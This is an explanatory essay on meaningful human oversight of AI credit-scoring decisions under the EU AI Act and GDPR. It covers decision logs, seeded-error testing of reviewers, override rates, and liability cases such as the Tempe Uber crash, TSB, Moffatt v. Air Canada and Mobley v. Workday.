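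As Sharma explains in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Banks keep these logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

Six months can be too short. If the electrician argues with the bank for four months, and an ombudsman then takes three more to request the log, the bank may already have deleted it. The Dutch case against Uber took six years. But data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. The bank could keep the records that explain the decision for as long as she can bring a claim, and delete the detailed record of its employee's clicks much sooner.

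Suppose a log shows that a reviewer opened a woman's file at 10:12:03 and confirmed the refusal at 10:13:01. This proves only that somebody used his account to open the file and confirm the refusal 58 seconds later. The entries would be the same if he had skimmed her doctor's letter or not read it at all. A gap of ten minutes would prove little more, since he might have been away from his desk.

Logs are better evidence that a review did not happen than that it did. ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, which is too little time to read the files, but even a much longer average could not establish that they had thought about them.

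Sharma, a consultant who has assessed about a dozen deployers, says that teams often offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. He would want to see the reviewer's name, what that person may decide, what should make them intervene, whom they then call, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. He says many mid-sized companies also have a record-keeping policy but can't show that it covers their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. His sample is small and comes from his own clients, but a bank can check for the same gaps in an afternoon.

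### A decision record for the electrician

A decision record adds what the log leaves out, namely what the reviewer considered and why he decided as he did. The AI Act prescribes no form for it. Suppose the bank has cut the caseload to 60 files a day and the electrician has asked for €30,000 to buy a van. Her record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What someone can check with it |
|---|---|---|
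| System version | Scoring model 4.2, cut-off 600, settings last changed on 3 March | Whether a later update would have changed the result |
| Output | Score 548, recommends refusal. Main factor: income after tax fell from €34,000 to €19,000 last year | Which data counted against her |
| What the reviewer saw | Score and factors, two years of accounts, doctor's letter (opened 10:14) | Whether he had information that the system lacked |
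| Time spent | 10:12 to 10:23, including a four-minute call to the applicant | Whether he could have read these documents |
| Decision | Confirms the refusal and offers a longer loan | What took effect |
| Reason | Illness explains the bad year, so I used the year before. Over three years the loan would cost her €910 a month, on top of €400 for existing debts. That is 46% of her income, and our limit is 40%. Over five years it would be 35%, and I would approve it. | Whether the facts support the refusal |
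| Authority | Loan officer 17, who may approve up to €50,000 against the system's advice without asking a manager | Whether he was free to decide otherwise |
| Later changes | None. The software keeps the original of any edited entry | Whether the bank tidied the file after she complained |

The software can fill in most of this record, but the reviewer has to write the reason. In this example he set aside the fall in income, which had caused the low score, and refused the three-year loan on other grounds. An ombudsman can see from this that he did more than agree with the system. The electrician can also dispute his reason, for example if €250 of her existing debts is a van lease that ends next month and he didn't know that.

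At one minute each, a reviewer would need more than eight hours to write 500 reasons and one hour to write 60. A bank that requires a real reason for every refusal therefore also has to limit reviewers' caseloads.

The bank should ask reviewers for a reason whether they confirm or override the system's output. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) warns that reviewers may have to justify disagreement more fully than agreement, which in a high-volume operation can quietly turn a support tool into the decision-maker.

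### From the record to an explanation

The record also lets the bank explain its decision to the electrician. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the CJEU considered what such an explanation must contain.

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit reference agency. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal blog, her credit score was good. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had broken the GDPR because it hadn't given her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, or at least hadn't adequately explained why it couldn't. The court responsible for enforcing that ruling then asked the CJEU what the agency had to tell her.

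*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press summary from the Court of Justice of the European Union, says that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm isn't enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. It may be appropriate to tell her how much the result would have changed with different data.

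The electrician's record partly meets this standard. It shows that the reviewer would approve the same sum over five years, but she may also want to know what would have changed her score. To find out, the bank would have to run model 4.2 again with her income from the year before. If she would then have scored 631, the bank can tell her that the year of illness took her below the cut-off.

The Court also limited the use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold an explanation. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

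This duty applies only to automated decisions, so a bank with a convincing human reviewer could avoid it. Article 86 of the AI Act reduces that advantage because it also covers decisions in which a human took a real part. It lets a person demand that the deployer explain, clearly and meaningfully, the role a high-risk system played in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must significantly affect her in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

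It is less clear when the electrician can use Article 86. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an online guide for deployers, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. That date formally stands, because the Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III and Article 86 is in a different chapter. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The bank's system may also fall outside the Act because it is an older model. Article 86 will probably not help her for now, and she would do better to argue that the refusal was automated.

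### The EDPS checklist

Records show what a reviewer did in one case, but not how often he would notice a mistake. In May 2026 the EDPS published a list of ways to check this and other parts of an oversight process, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. It wrote the checklist so that EU institutions can assess themselves, and says it is not a formal test of compliance. DLA Piper recommends it to companies too. Five of its points would change how the bank works:

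- Reviewers have a maximum workload for each shift and do no other tasks while reviewing. The EDPS suggests no number, so a bank could set the maximum at 500.
- The organisation records every override and analyses them.
- Auditors check a fixed share of the decision logs, for example 10%, including both approvals and refusals.
- Testers regularly insert anomalies among the cases and measure how accurately and quickly reviewers respond, provided that this harms neither the reviewers' work nor any member of the public.
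- Reviewers can halt the whole system if they suspect a general fault, without fear of reprisal.

Sampling gives the bank some idea of the mistakes its reviewer misses. With the old caseload, he let through about seven wrong refusals a day. An auditor who checked a tenth of his work would find about fourteen of them in a month of 20 working days. She would have to decide each case before seeing his verdict, or she would tend to agree with it. At ten minutes per file, the 50 files she checked each day would take her more than eight hours. She also could not check her own verdicts on refused applicants against repayments.

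Written authority to halt the system is weak evidence of oversight if nobody has ever used it. A bank could test that authority with a drill in which a reviewer reports that every self-employed applicant since nine o'clock has had the same score. The bank would time how long it takes to stop all the decision letters and note any delays its policy doesn't mention, such as the reviewer having to find a manager who is at lunch.

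The checklist includes no results from organisations that have used it, so its value depends on the reasons for each point. The EDPS also says that oversight has limits, and that a system that often needs people to step in to prevent harm shouldn't be in use until someone has fixed it. A long list of mistakes caught by reviewers may therefore show both that the reviewers are good and that the bank bought a bad system.

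### What an override rate hides

The simplest figure to report is the share of outputs that reviewers override. A rate near zero is as ambiguous as the Spanish police officers' 95% agreement with VioGén. DLA Piper points out that a high rate may come from a badly calibrated system, poor training or a confusing screen.

A rate in between is no easier to interpret. Suppose again that 10 of the day's 500 recommended refusals are wrong, and compare three reviewers who each override eight:

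| Reviewer | Override rate | Wrong refusals caught | Correct refusals overturned | Share of wrong refusals caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 1.6% | 7 | 1 | 70% |
| Works as the bank's reviewer does now | 1.6% | 3 | 5 | 30% |
| Picks eight files at random | 1.6% | 0.16 | 7.84 | 1.6% |

The random reviewer catches a wrong refusal only by luck, about once every six days, but his override rate is the same as the careful reviewer's. If a regulator or manager treated a 1.6% override rate as the sign of healthy oversight, staff could reach it by overriding decisions at random, without opening a file.

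The bank can learn more by following the loans that its reviewers approved against the system's advice. If a wrong refusal is one where the applicant would have repaid, about seven in eight of the careful reviewer's overrides will be repaid, but only one in fifty of the random reviewer's. The bank has to wait a year or more for these results, and they don't cover applicants whose wrong refusals a reviewer left in place.

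### Planting known errors

To measure what reviewers miss, the bank needs files for which it already knows the right answer. It can create a seeded error by taking an old application from a customer who repaid her loan, changing the details that identify her, and introducing a fault that makes the system recommend refusal. For example, someone enters her income as €3,400 when the payslip in the file shows €34,000. The reviewer passes the test if he notices the error and overrides the recommendation. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

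Suppose the bank plants 50 such files and the reviewer catches 15. His measured hit rate is 30%, but with so few files luck plays a large part. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where p is the measured rate, n is the number of files, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

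With p = 0.30 and n = 50, the interval for the reviewer's catch rate runs from about 19% to 44%. If the bank repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The bank can reasonably tell a regulator that its reviewer misses more than half of such errors, but not whether he catches one in five or two in five. If he caught 60 errors in 200 files, the interval would narrow to between 24% and 37%.

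The same uncertainty affects claims of improvement. Suppose the bank shows reviewers the full income history, repeats the test with 50 new files, and finds that they catch 22 of them. The rate has risen from 30% to 44%, but the true change could plausibly be between a fall of 5 points and a rise of 33, so the bank cannot yet tell whether showing the full history helped.

The way the bank plants the files matters as much as the number. If it planted all 50 in one day, about 12% of that day's files would be wrong instead of 2%, and people notice errors more readily when they are common. Planting one a day for ten weeks would be much closer to normal conditions. Each planted file should replace a real one in the day's quota so that the test doesn't add to the workload, and the software must stop any letter from going out.

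The errors should also resemble the ones that matter. Suppose 25 of the 50 files contained typing mistakes and 25 contained a letter explaining a bad year, and the reviewer caught 13 of the first group and 2 of the second. His overall rate is still 30%, but he misses nearly all the cases like the electrician's. Even with such small groups, the difference is too large to be due to chance.

Finally, the bank has to plant some correct refusals as well. Otherwise a reviewer who overrides everything would get a perfect score.

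### Writing for the file and watching the staff

Once reviewers know that auditors read their reasons, some will write to satisfy the auditors. They can put "I have considered all the circumstances and agree with the recommendation" in any file, or use a language model to produce a more specific paragraph in seconds, which would make the record look better without improving the review.

The bank can make it harder for reviewers to invent reasons by requiring each reason to mention a fact from the documents that the score doesn't use, or to say that there is none. An auditor can check that against the file in a minute. She can also search for identical sentences and ask a reviewer to explain a case he decided that morning. Seeded errors help too, because a reviewer who justifies refusing an applicant whose income was deliberately mistyped has not checked the payslip. These checks don't expose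 a reviewer who invents reasons carefully, but doing so takes nearly as much effort as reading the file.

A harder objection is that all this evidence comes from watching employees. The log records when the reviewer opened each document, and the tests are designed to catch his mistakes. A manager could use the same data to punish slow readers, who may be the ones doing the job properly. If the bank disciplines people for missing seeded errors, they'll protect themselves by overriding more often, even when the system's refusal was correct.

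The EDPS says failures should lead to a review of the system, not to scapegoating. To follow this, the bank could tell staff about the tests but not which files are planted, report results for the whole team, and use them first to decide whether the caseload is too high. Managers would see individual results only if one person did far worse than colleagues under the same conditions. Mondaq says employee monitoring may itself need a DPIA, so the bank may have to assess the risks of collecting this evidence before it starts.

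Oversight records can also expose applicants' private information. The electrician's letter contains health information, and copying her diagnosis into the record would expose it to every later auditor. The reviewer needs to write only that illness explains the bad year. The EDPS also recommends hiding sensitive data that reviewers don't strictly need. That is sensible in general, but a bank that automatically hid everything medical would keep the reviewer from seeing the one document that explains her income.

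### What small deployers can afford

A large bank can pay for an audit team, but a credit union that refuses six people a day may not be able to. To keep errors rare, the credit union might plant an error in one of every 50 refused files, but it would take about 20 months to run 50 tests. By then the provider would have updated the system, and the reviewer might have left.

The credit union has other options. It can give each file twenty minutes and still finish in two hours. A second employee can also decide one case a day without seeing the first employee's decision. Several small lenders that use the same system could share a set of planted files and combine their results, although the combined results would describe the group rather than any one reviewer.

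Paperwork also takes up a larger share of a small lender's time. One unofficial form that combines the two impact assessments, the *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, is 64 pages long. Two free resources can help, but neither replaces the template that the lender will have to submit. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes a desktop program from the Catalan data protection authority that rates four risk indicators for each right a system affects. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a method for EU-funded researchers, with a disclaimer that it isn't official EU guidance.

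Sharma advises organisations with few resources to list their AI systems first, then write down why each is or isn't high-risk, then name the reviewers for the riskiest ones, and only then test whether logs and incident procedures work. This is practical for a company that doesn't know what software it has. A credit union with one scoring system could finish the first three steps in a day, and would learn more from spending the rest of the week on the fourth.

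### Evidence that the provider holds

The bank's diligence won't be enough if another company holds the evidence. Jankov and Piernot observe in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the information to do so. Companies tend to log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, settings or thresholds that produced a particular result. Providers also update or replace the models they host, so a system the bank tested in spring may behave differently by autumn.

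The provider may lack information as well. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a hypothetical recruitment system built on another company's language model. The system's provider must show that the whole product complies with the Act, but it depends on the model's supplier for technical information. If the supplier withholds that information, the employer that buys the system may struggle to oversee it. The paper works through a simplified example and doesn't measure how often this happens.

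The law covers part of the chain. Under the amended Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. There is an exception for some free and open-source components. The article doesn't require a similar agreement between the provider and the bank. The bank gets the instructions for use, which must explain how to collect and interpret the logs where this is relevant, but for anything else it has to negotiate. Before it signs, it could ask for:

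- The model version, settings and main factors with every score, in a form that the bank can store itself.
- Notice before each update, with time to repeat the tests.
- Copies of any logs on the provider's servers, for as long as customers can bring claims and after the contract ends.
- A separate copy of the system in which to prepare seeded errors.
- Permission to show the information to regulators and courts, including information that the provider considers secret.
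- Answers within a fixed number of days when an applicant asks for an explanation.

Saving the details of each score on the day it is produced is safer than relying on a promise to reconstruct them later, because the provider may no longer be able to run the old model. This matters most for models from an outside supplier, who can withdraw a version without asking the bank.

The provider may refuse some of these terms. A small lender has little bargaining power, and a provider has good reasons not to let thousands of customers inspect its model. As a compromise, the provider could give the lender the factors behind each score and let only an authority or an independent auditor examine the model itself. This is close to how the CJEU deals with trade secrets. Lenders could also negotiate through their trade association, which a provider would find harder to ignore than a single lender.

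Public bodies can get some of the evidence without a contract. Under the amended Article 77, an equality body that needs documents kept under the AI Act can request them from the market surveillance authority, which can demand them from the provider or the deployer. If the body suspected that the system gave self-employed women lower scores, it could ask for the technical documentation and the logs. It might not get the reviewer's reasons, because the AI Act doesn't clearly require the bank to record them.

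## Who answers for the decision

Suppose the bank's records show that nobody read the electrician's letter before the bank refused her. The obvious person to hold responsible is the employee who clicked "confirm". He may become what Elish (2019) calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can absorb the blame, although he had little control over the system. This protects the technology, and often the people who designed and managed it.

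One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which early news coverage blamed on the operators. They had made mistakes, including shutting off emergency pumps. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it wrongly from a different tank. The plant's managers had also ignored a filter that kept clogging.

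Elish doesn't claim that this always happens. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses. The press blamed the computer rather than the technicians, who couldn't have known about the fault, and the accidents became public only after investigators had traced them to the manufacturer. Elish expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents, and her paper concerns public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. A wrongful loan refusal seldom makes the news, so the bank's reviewer probably risks more blame from his managers than from journalists.

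### A death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was using to test its own automated driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to monitor the software and take over in an emergency. Elish discussed the case during the investigation and thought Vasquez might become a moral crumple zone.

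NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US transport safety board's report on the crash, found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed it not to brake in an emergency if braking would only make a crash less severe, and had switched off the car maker's own automatic braking to avoid radar interference. Emergency braking was therefore left to the operator, Vasquez, who looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The investigators concluded that she was streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said she was looking at a work phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react in time.

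The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's ineffective supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Every car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors said they rarely looked at the recordings. Vasquez had driven the same stretch of road earlier that evening and looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Uber's test division had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. When testing resumed nine months after the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that raise an alert if the operator looks away for several seconds.

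The board doesn't assign fault, even when it names a "probable cause". Still, Visual Expert, a website critical of the findings, calls it surprising that the board ranked the company's failings below the operator's despite accepting that people are poor at monitoring automation.

The local prosecutor had worked with Uber before, so Polk, another county's attorney, decided whether to charge the company. She found "no basis for criminal liability" (Polk, 2019). Her one-page letter gives no reasons, so it doesn't show how she weighed the unwatched recordings or the missing second operator. By then Uber had settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised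 probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car alone, and the prosecutor replied that she had had one job.

The case only partly fits Elish's idea. Vasquez had more than a little control, because she could have put the phone away, and watching the road would probably have been enough to prevent the crash, so blaming her was not a mistake. But the people who removed her colleague and left the recordings unwatched also had control, and none of them faced charges. Uber didn't escape accountability entirely, since it gave investigators an account of its conduct and paid a settlement.

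The bank's reviewer fits the idea better than Vasquez does. She could have watched the road, but he can't read 500 files.

### Matching responsibility to authority

A fairer rule is that people answer for the choices they had the power, information and resources to make differently. Applied to the bank, it might give this:

| Decision | Who answers | Authority that person needs | A question to expect |
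|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the system | Head of lending | To reject the provider or insist on tests | Why did you think it could score irregular incomes? |
| Setting the cut-off score | Credit risk manager | To change it, and to see whom each change affects | Why 600 and not 580? |
| Staffing the review | Operations manager, and whoever sets her budget | To hire, limit caseloads and let refusals wait | How could one person read 500 files? |
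| Each refusal | Reviewer, for the files he had time to read | To approve a loan, phone applicants and return a file unread | Why didn't the doctor's letter change your mind? |
| Monitoring | Risk officer outside the lending department | To see all logs and test results and report to the board | When did you notice that refusals of self-employed people had doubled? |
| Stopping the system | The same risk officer, or the board if it overrules her | To suspend it without the lending department's consent | Why was it still running on Thursday? |

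Giving the reviewer authority to return files unread would change the bank most. At present his screen has only two buttons, "confirm" and "override", so he has to certify a review even when he had no time for one. With a third button for returning files, he could read 60 properly and send back 440. The operations manager would then have a visible backlog by the end of the first day. If she told him to confirm the returned files anyway, she would answer for those refusals, while he would still answer for the 60 he had read.

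Responsibility can also be unclear when one manager's decision affects another's work. Suppose the credit risk manager raises the cut-off from 600 to 620, and recommended refusals rise from 500 to 650 a day. If each reviewer handles 60 files a day, the bank now needs eleven reviewers instead of nine, although the operations manager has changed nothing. Each manager can say that her own decision was sound. The bank could avoid this by requiring both managers to approve any change by one that affects the other's work.

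None of this should matter to the electrician when she complains. The bank as an organisation owes her the explanation, and she shouldn't have to work out which manager to ask.

### Named managers in British banks

A bank can adopt a table like this as internal policy, but the forum is then the manager's own boss, who may have wanted the quota. In the UK, regulators provide an additional, outside forum. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, a bank must assign specified responsibilities to named senior managers. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can then act against a manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in her area.

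The best-known case about technology concerns TSB, a British bank that moved its customers to a new IT platform in April 2018. The platform failed at once, affecting every branch, and TSB paid customers £32.7 million in redress. According to the Bank of England, chief information officer Carlos Abarca had assured the board that the main supplier was ready, without making sure that TSB had enough evidence of this. The Bank's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined him £81,620, after a 30% discount for settling. TSB itself was fined £48.65 million, about 600 times as much.

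The case didn't involve AI, but the same mistake would be easy to make with AI. A manager could rely on the provider's brochure and tell the bank's board that "a trained employee reviews every refusal" without checking how much time the employee has for each review.

O'Connor calls the TSB fine a "relatively rare" example of action against an individual under the regime. Another came in 2018, when the regulators fined the chief executive of Barclays about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. Managers can see from these cases that they could be fined personally, but not that a fine is likely.

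The regime has no special role for AI. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, expects the heads of operations and risk to get most of the attention, but thinks a manager in charge of credit applications could also have to answer for an AI tool that handles them. It doubts that she could avoid responsibility by blaming the IT department. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee asked the FCA to provide guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers need before they use AI.

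The FCA responded in October with examples of good practice in *AI in financial services* (FCA, 2026). National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* summarises them as saying that senior managers should take reasonable steps to understand the AI risks in their areas, seek expertise where they need it, and ensure that human oversight is meaningful and not a formality. The FCA proposed no new rules. It also found that some firms had introduced AI tools before working out who was in charge of them, which left gaps in accountability. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complains that the publication does little to clarify what the regulator expects. An operations manager might agree, since she could infer from "meaningful" that 500 files are too many, but not whether 100 would be acceptable.

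### Scapegoats and excessive caution

Naming one person as responsible may only determine who takes the blame, without giving that person the means to prevent a failure. The bank could make the operations manager responsible for staffing the review, give her a budget for only one reviewer, and dismiss her when reporters start asking questions.

Naming the responsible manager before anything goes wrong, rather than choosing a culprit afterwards, lets her refuse the role until she has the staff she needs. She can also object in writing, so that whoever rejects her objection has to answer for the decision. But a manager who can't afford to refuse may sign anyway. It therefore matters that the regulators fined TSB as well as Abarca, because a bank that is fined too can't escape the penalty by blaming an employee.

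The other worry is that managers who fear for their careers will reject useful systems. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the parliamentary committee heard evidence of this. The firm imagines a manager who approves an AI tool after good test results. The tool cuts waiting times from a month to two days and gives 95% of customers the same outcome as before, but fails the other 5% badly. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager isn't personally culpable, but thinks the regime leaves the matter arguable.

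Her position would be much worse if she had approved the tool on the assumption that staff would catch the bad 5%, then given them 50 seconds per file. The law requires reasonable steps, not perfect results, so a manager can usually protect herself by testing whether the safeguards work, which is welcome. But a frightened manager might also protect herself with less effort, by commissioning a memo or adding another signature, and this would only give the bank more nominal review. Regulators can discourage this by asking for her test results before asking for her policies.

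### When the bank becomes the provider

Article 25 of the AI Act sometimes makes the bank the provider of the system, even if the bank's managers say that the software company should answer for its mistakes. Like Article 26, Article 25 applies to credit scoring from December 2027.

A deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, although it and the original provider may divide the duties differently by contract. It also takes on those duties if it turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, as a bank does when it uses a general assistant for credit scoring.

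A deployer also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies the system and the system is still high-risk afterwards. Moving the cut-off within a range that the manual allows wouldn't count, because the provider has already planned for it. Retraining the model on the bank's own customers and adding data about their shopping might well count. Tampering with oversight arguably might too. Suppose the bank's IT staff disable the provider's lock on the "confirm" button to save time, so that the reviewer no longer has to open the income history first. The provider's original assessment didn't foresee the change, and the system may no longer meet the Act's requirements for human oversight. On that reading, the bank would have become the provider of a system it doesn't fully understand. No court has had to decide this, but the risk is a good reason for the bank to keep the lock in place.

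The original provider must then cooperate with the bank and give it the information and technical access it needs. The provider has no such duty if it clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. A bank that ignored such a notice would have to assess and document the system without the provider's help.

### Responsibility along a supply chain

A label such as "provider" suggests that one company made the system, which is often untrue. In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh (2023) argue that many systems depend on several companies passing data to one another while the system runs. The electrician's score might depend on the bank, the scoring company, a credit agency that reports her debts, a supplier of the underlying model and a cloud company that runs it. Thompson's many hands all worked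 for governments, but the people in a supply chain work for different employers, often in different countries, and nobody is in charge of them all.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see along its supply chain. The bank knows the scoring company, but may not know that the scoring company buys income estimates from a third firm, which changed its method in May. If the new method underestimates irregular incomes, the bank's inquiry will stop at the scoring company, which can't explain the error either. Large suppliers also tend to offer standard terms that make customers responsible for how they use the service, which moves responsibility towards companies that know less and can change less. The paper is a conceptual analysis, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it explains why a regulator who questions only the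 bank may never find the cause.

The bank and the provider can agree by contract which of them finally pays. The provider might agree to reimburse the bank for claims caused by faulty scores, up to €100,000 a year. If 400 applicants win €1,000 each, the bank gets €100,000 back and bears the other €300,000. But a careful provider will exclude claims caused by the bank ignoring the provider's instructions. If the manual set a limit of 60 files a day and the bank assigned 500, the bank would probably bear the full €400,000.

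Contracts can't remove the bank's duties under Article 26 of the AI Act, and they can't take away the electrician's rights, because she never signed them. British regulators take the same view of AI suppliers. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) says the FCA has consistently told firms that they can't outsource responsibility to algorithms or vendors. Regulators had already applied this principle to TSB and Abarca in a case involving an IT supplier.

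### The chatbot and the job applicants

Courts have begun to decide who pays when a deployer's AI causes harm, though they have decided little about credit. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small case, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Another page on the site said he couldn't, and the airline refused him the discount.

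A civil tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. It found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one page of the site was more reliable than another.

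Lack of oversight hurt the airline because it had no proof of reasonable care. Records of staff testing the chatbot's answers against the airline's fare rules might at least have given the company an argument. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but a bank that blames its agent for cutting an overdraft should expect a similar ruling.

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether the software's supplier can be liable too. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many American employers use to screen applicants, and received no offer. He claims the software discriminates by race, age and disability. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested to the court that no person had made the decision.

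Workday replied that employers make the decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent, because employers had allegedly delegated to its software the rejection of some candidates and the advancement of others. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for the age claim to go ahead as a collective action, which applicants aged 40 and over could join. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates, and she can still withdraw the approval after seeing more evidence.

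When recruiters approve an AI system's recommendations without considering each candidate, a provider like Workday faces more legal risk, because it is harder to argue that it only supplied a tool. Skipping the review doesn't protect the employers either, since an employer can be liable for what its agent does. They may also have to justify a screening method that filters out older applicants, and a recruiter who only clicked through the recommendations can't explain it.

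### California's ban on blaming the machine

California now bars by statute a defence like the one the tribunal rejected in Air Canada's case. Under AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to both providers and deployers, who can still dispute that their conduct caused the harm, that they could have foreseen it, or that they alone were at fault.

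Suppose a Californian bank had deployed the agent that cut the electrician's overdraft. Under AB 316, the bank couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody had told the agent to do it. But the law doesn't make the bank automatically liable. The electrician would still have to show, for example, that the bank was careless, and the unrestricted login and vague approval request would help her do so. A bank that had restricted the login and tested its controls could still argue that it had acted reasonably.

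### How far European liability law reaches

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove damage, a defect and the link between them, but not carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume some of these points in certain cases, such as when the product does not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage.

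The Directive applies mainly to manufacturers. A deployer falls under it if it substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, markets the product under its own name, or develops one for its own use. The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the electrician can't claim under it for a wrongful refusal or a failed payment.

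The Directive would matter far more after a crash like the one in Tempe. Uber had developed the driving software for its own use, so it would probably count as a manufacturer under the Directive. The operator's inattention wouldn't reduce Uber's liability to the victim's family, although the pedestrian's own conduct could. A company that both makes and deploys a system therefore can't reduce its liability to a victim by blaming the person monitoring it. If the deployer is a separate company, bypassed review doesn't by itself bring it under the Directive, but national law may let a manufacturer that has paid the victim recover some of the money from a careless deployer.

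A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have reached deployers more directly. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. In fault-based claims, the directive would have let courts presume that a company's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. For a deployer of a high-risk system, that fault could have been failing to follow the instructions or monitor the system. A bank that ignored the provider's caseload limit would have been exposed to that presumption.

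The proposal also had a gap, because according to one of its recitals it didn't need to cover harm that followed from a human assessment when the AI had only given advice. A nominal reviewer might have let the bank argue that a person had made the decision and that the ordinary rules of evidence applied. The proposal's withdrawal leaves such claims to national law, which varies by country.

Data protection law probably gives the electrician her best claim. Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for damage caused by a breach, and a company avoids liability only if it proves that it wasn't in any way responsible. If a court regards the reviewer's click as symbolic, the refusal counts as an automated decision, and the bank may have breached Article 22. She still has to prove her loss. If she borrowed from another lender and paid €1,200 more in interest, she can claim that amount,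 but the bank may reply that a careful reviewer would have refused her too. That argument could defeat her claim for the interest even if the review wasn't genuine.

### Fault, strict liability and the cost of real review

None of these laws makes a lender pay simply for wrongly refusing a loan. Legislators who wanted such a rule would have to choose whether the lender should pay only when it had been careless or however careful it had been. That choice affects how much the lender gains from having people actually review its decisions.

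Suppose the bank owes €1,000 for every wrongful refusal that leads to a successful claim. Its single reviewer misses seven a day, or 1,750 in a year of 250 working days. Nine more reviewers would cost €450,000 a year, and suppose that they cut the misses to three a day, or 750 a year. Let *p* be the share of wrongly refused applicants who would claim successfully if the bank were always liable. Let *q* be the chance that a court mistakes the old, nominal review for a careful one, and assume that courts always recognise real review. By hiring the nine reviewers, the bank would save this much in compensation:

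$$\text{Strict liability: } 1{,}000{,}000\,p \qquad \text{Fault: } 1{,}750{,}000\,p\,(1-q)$$

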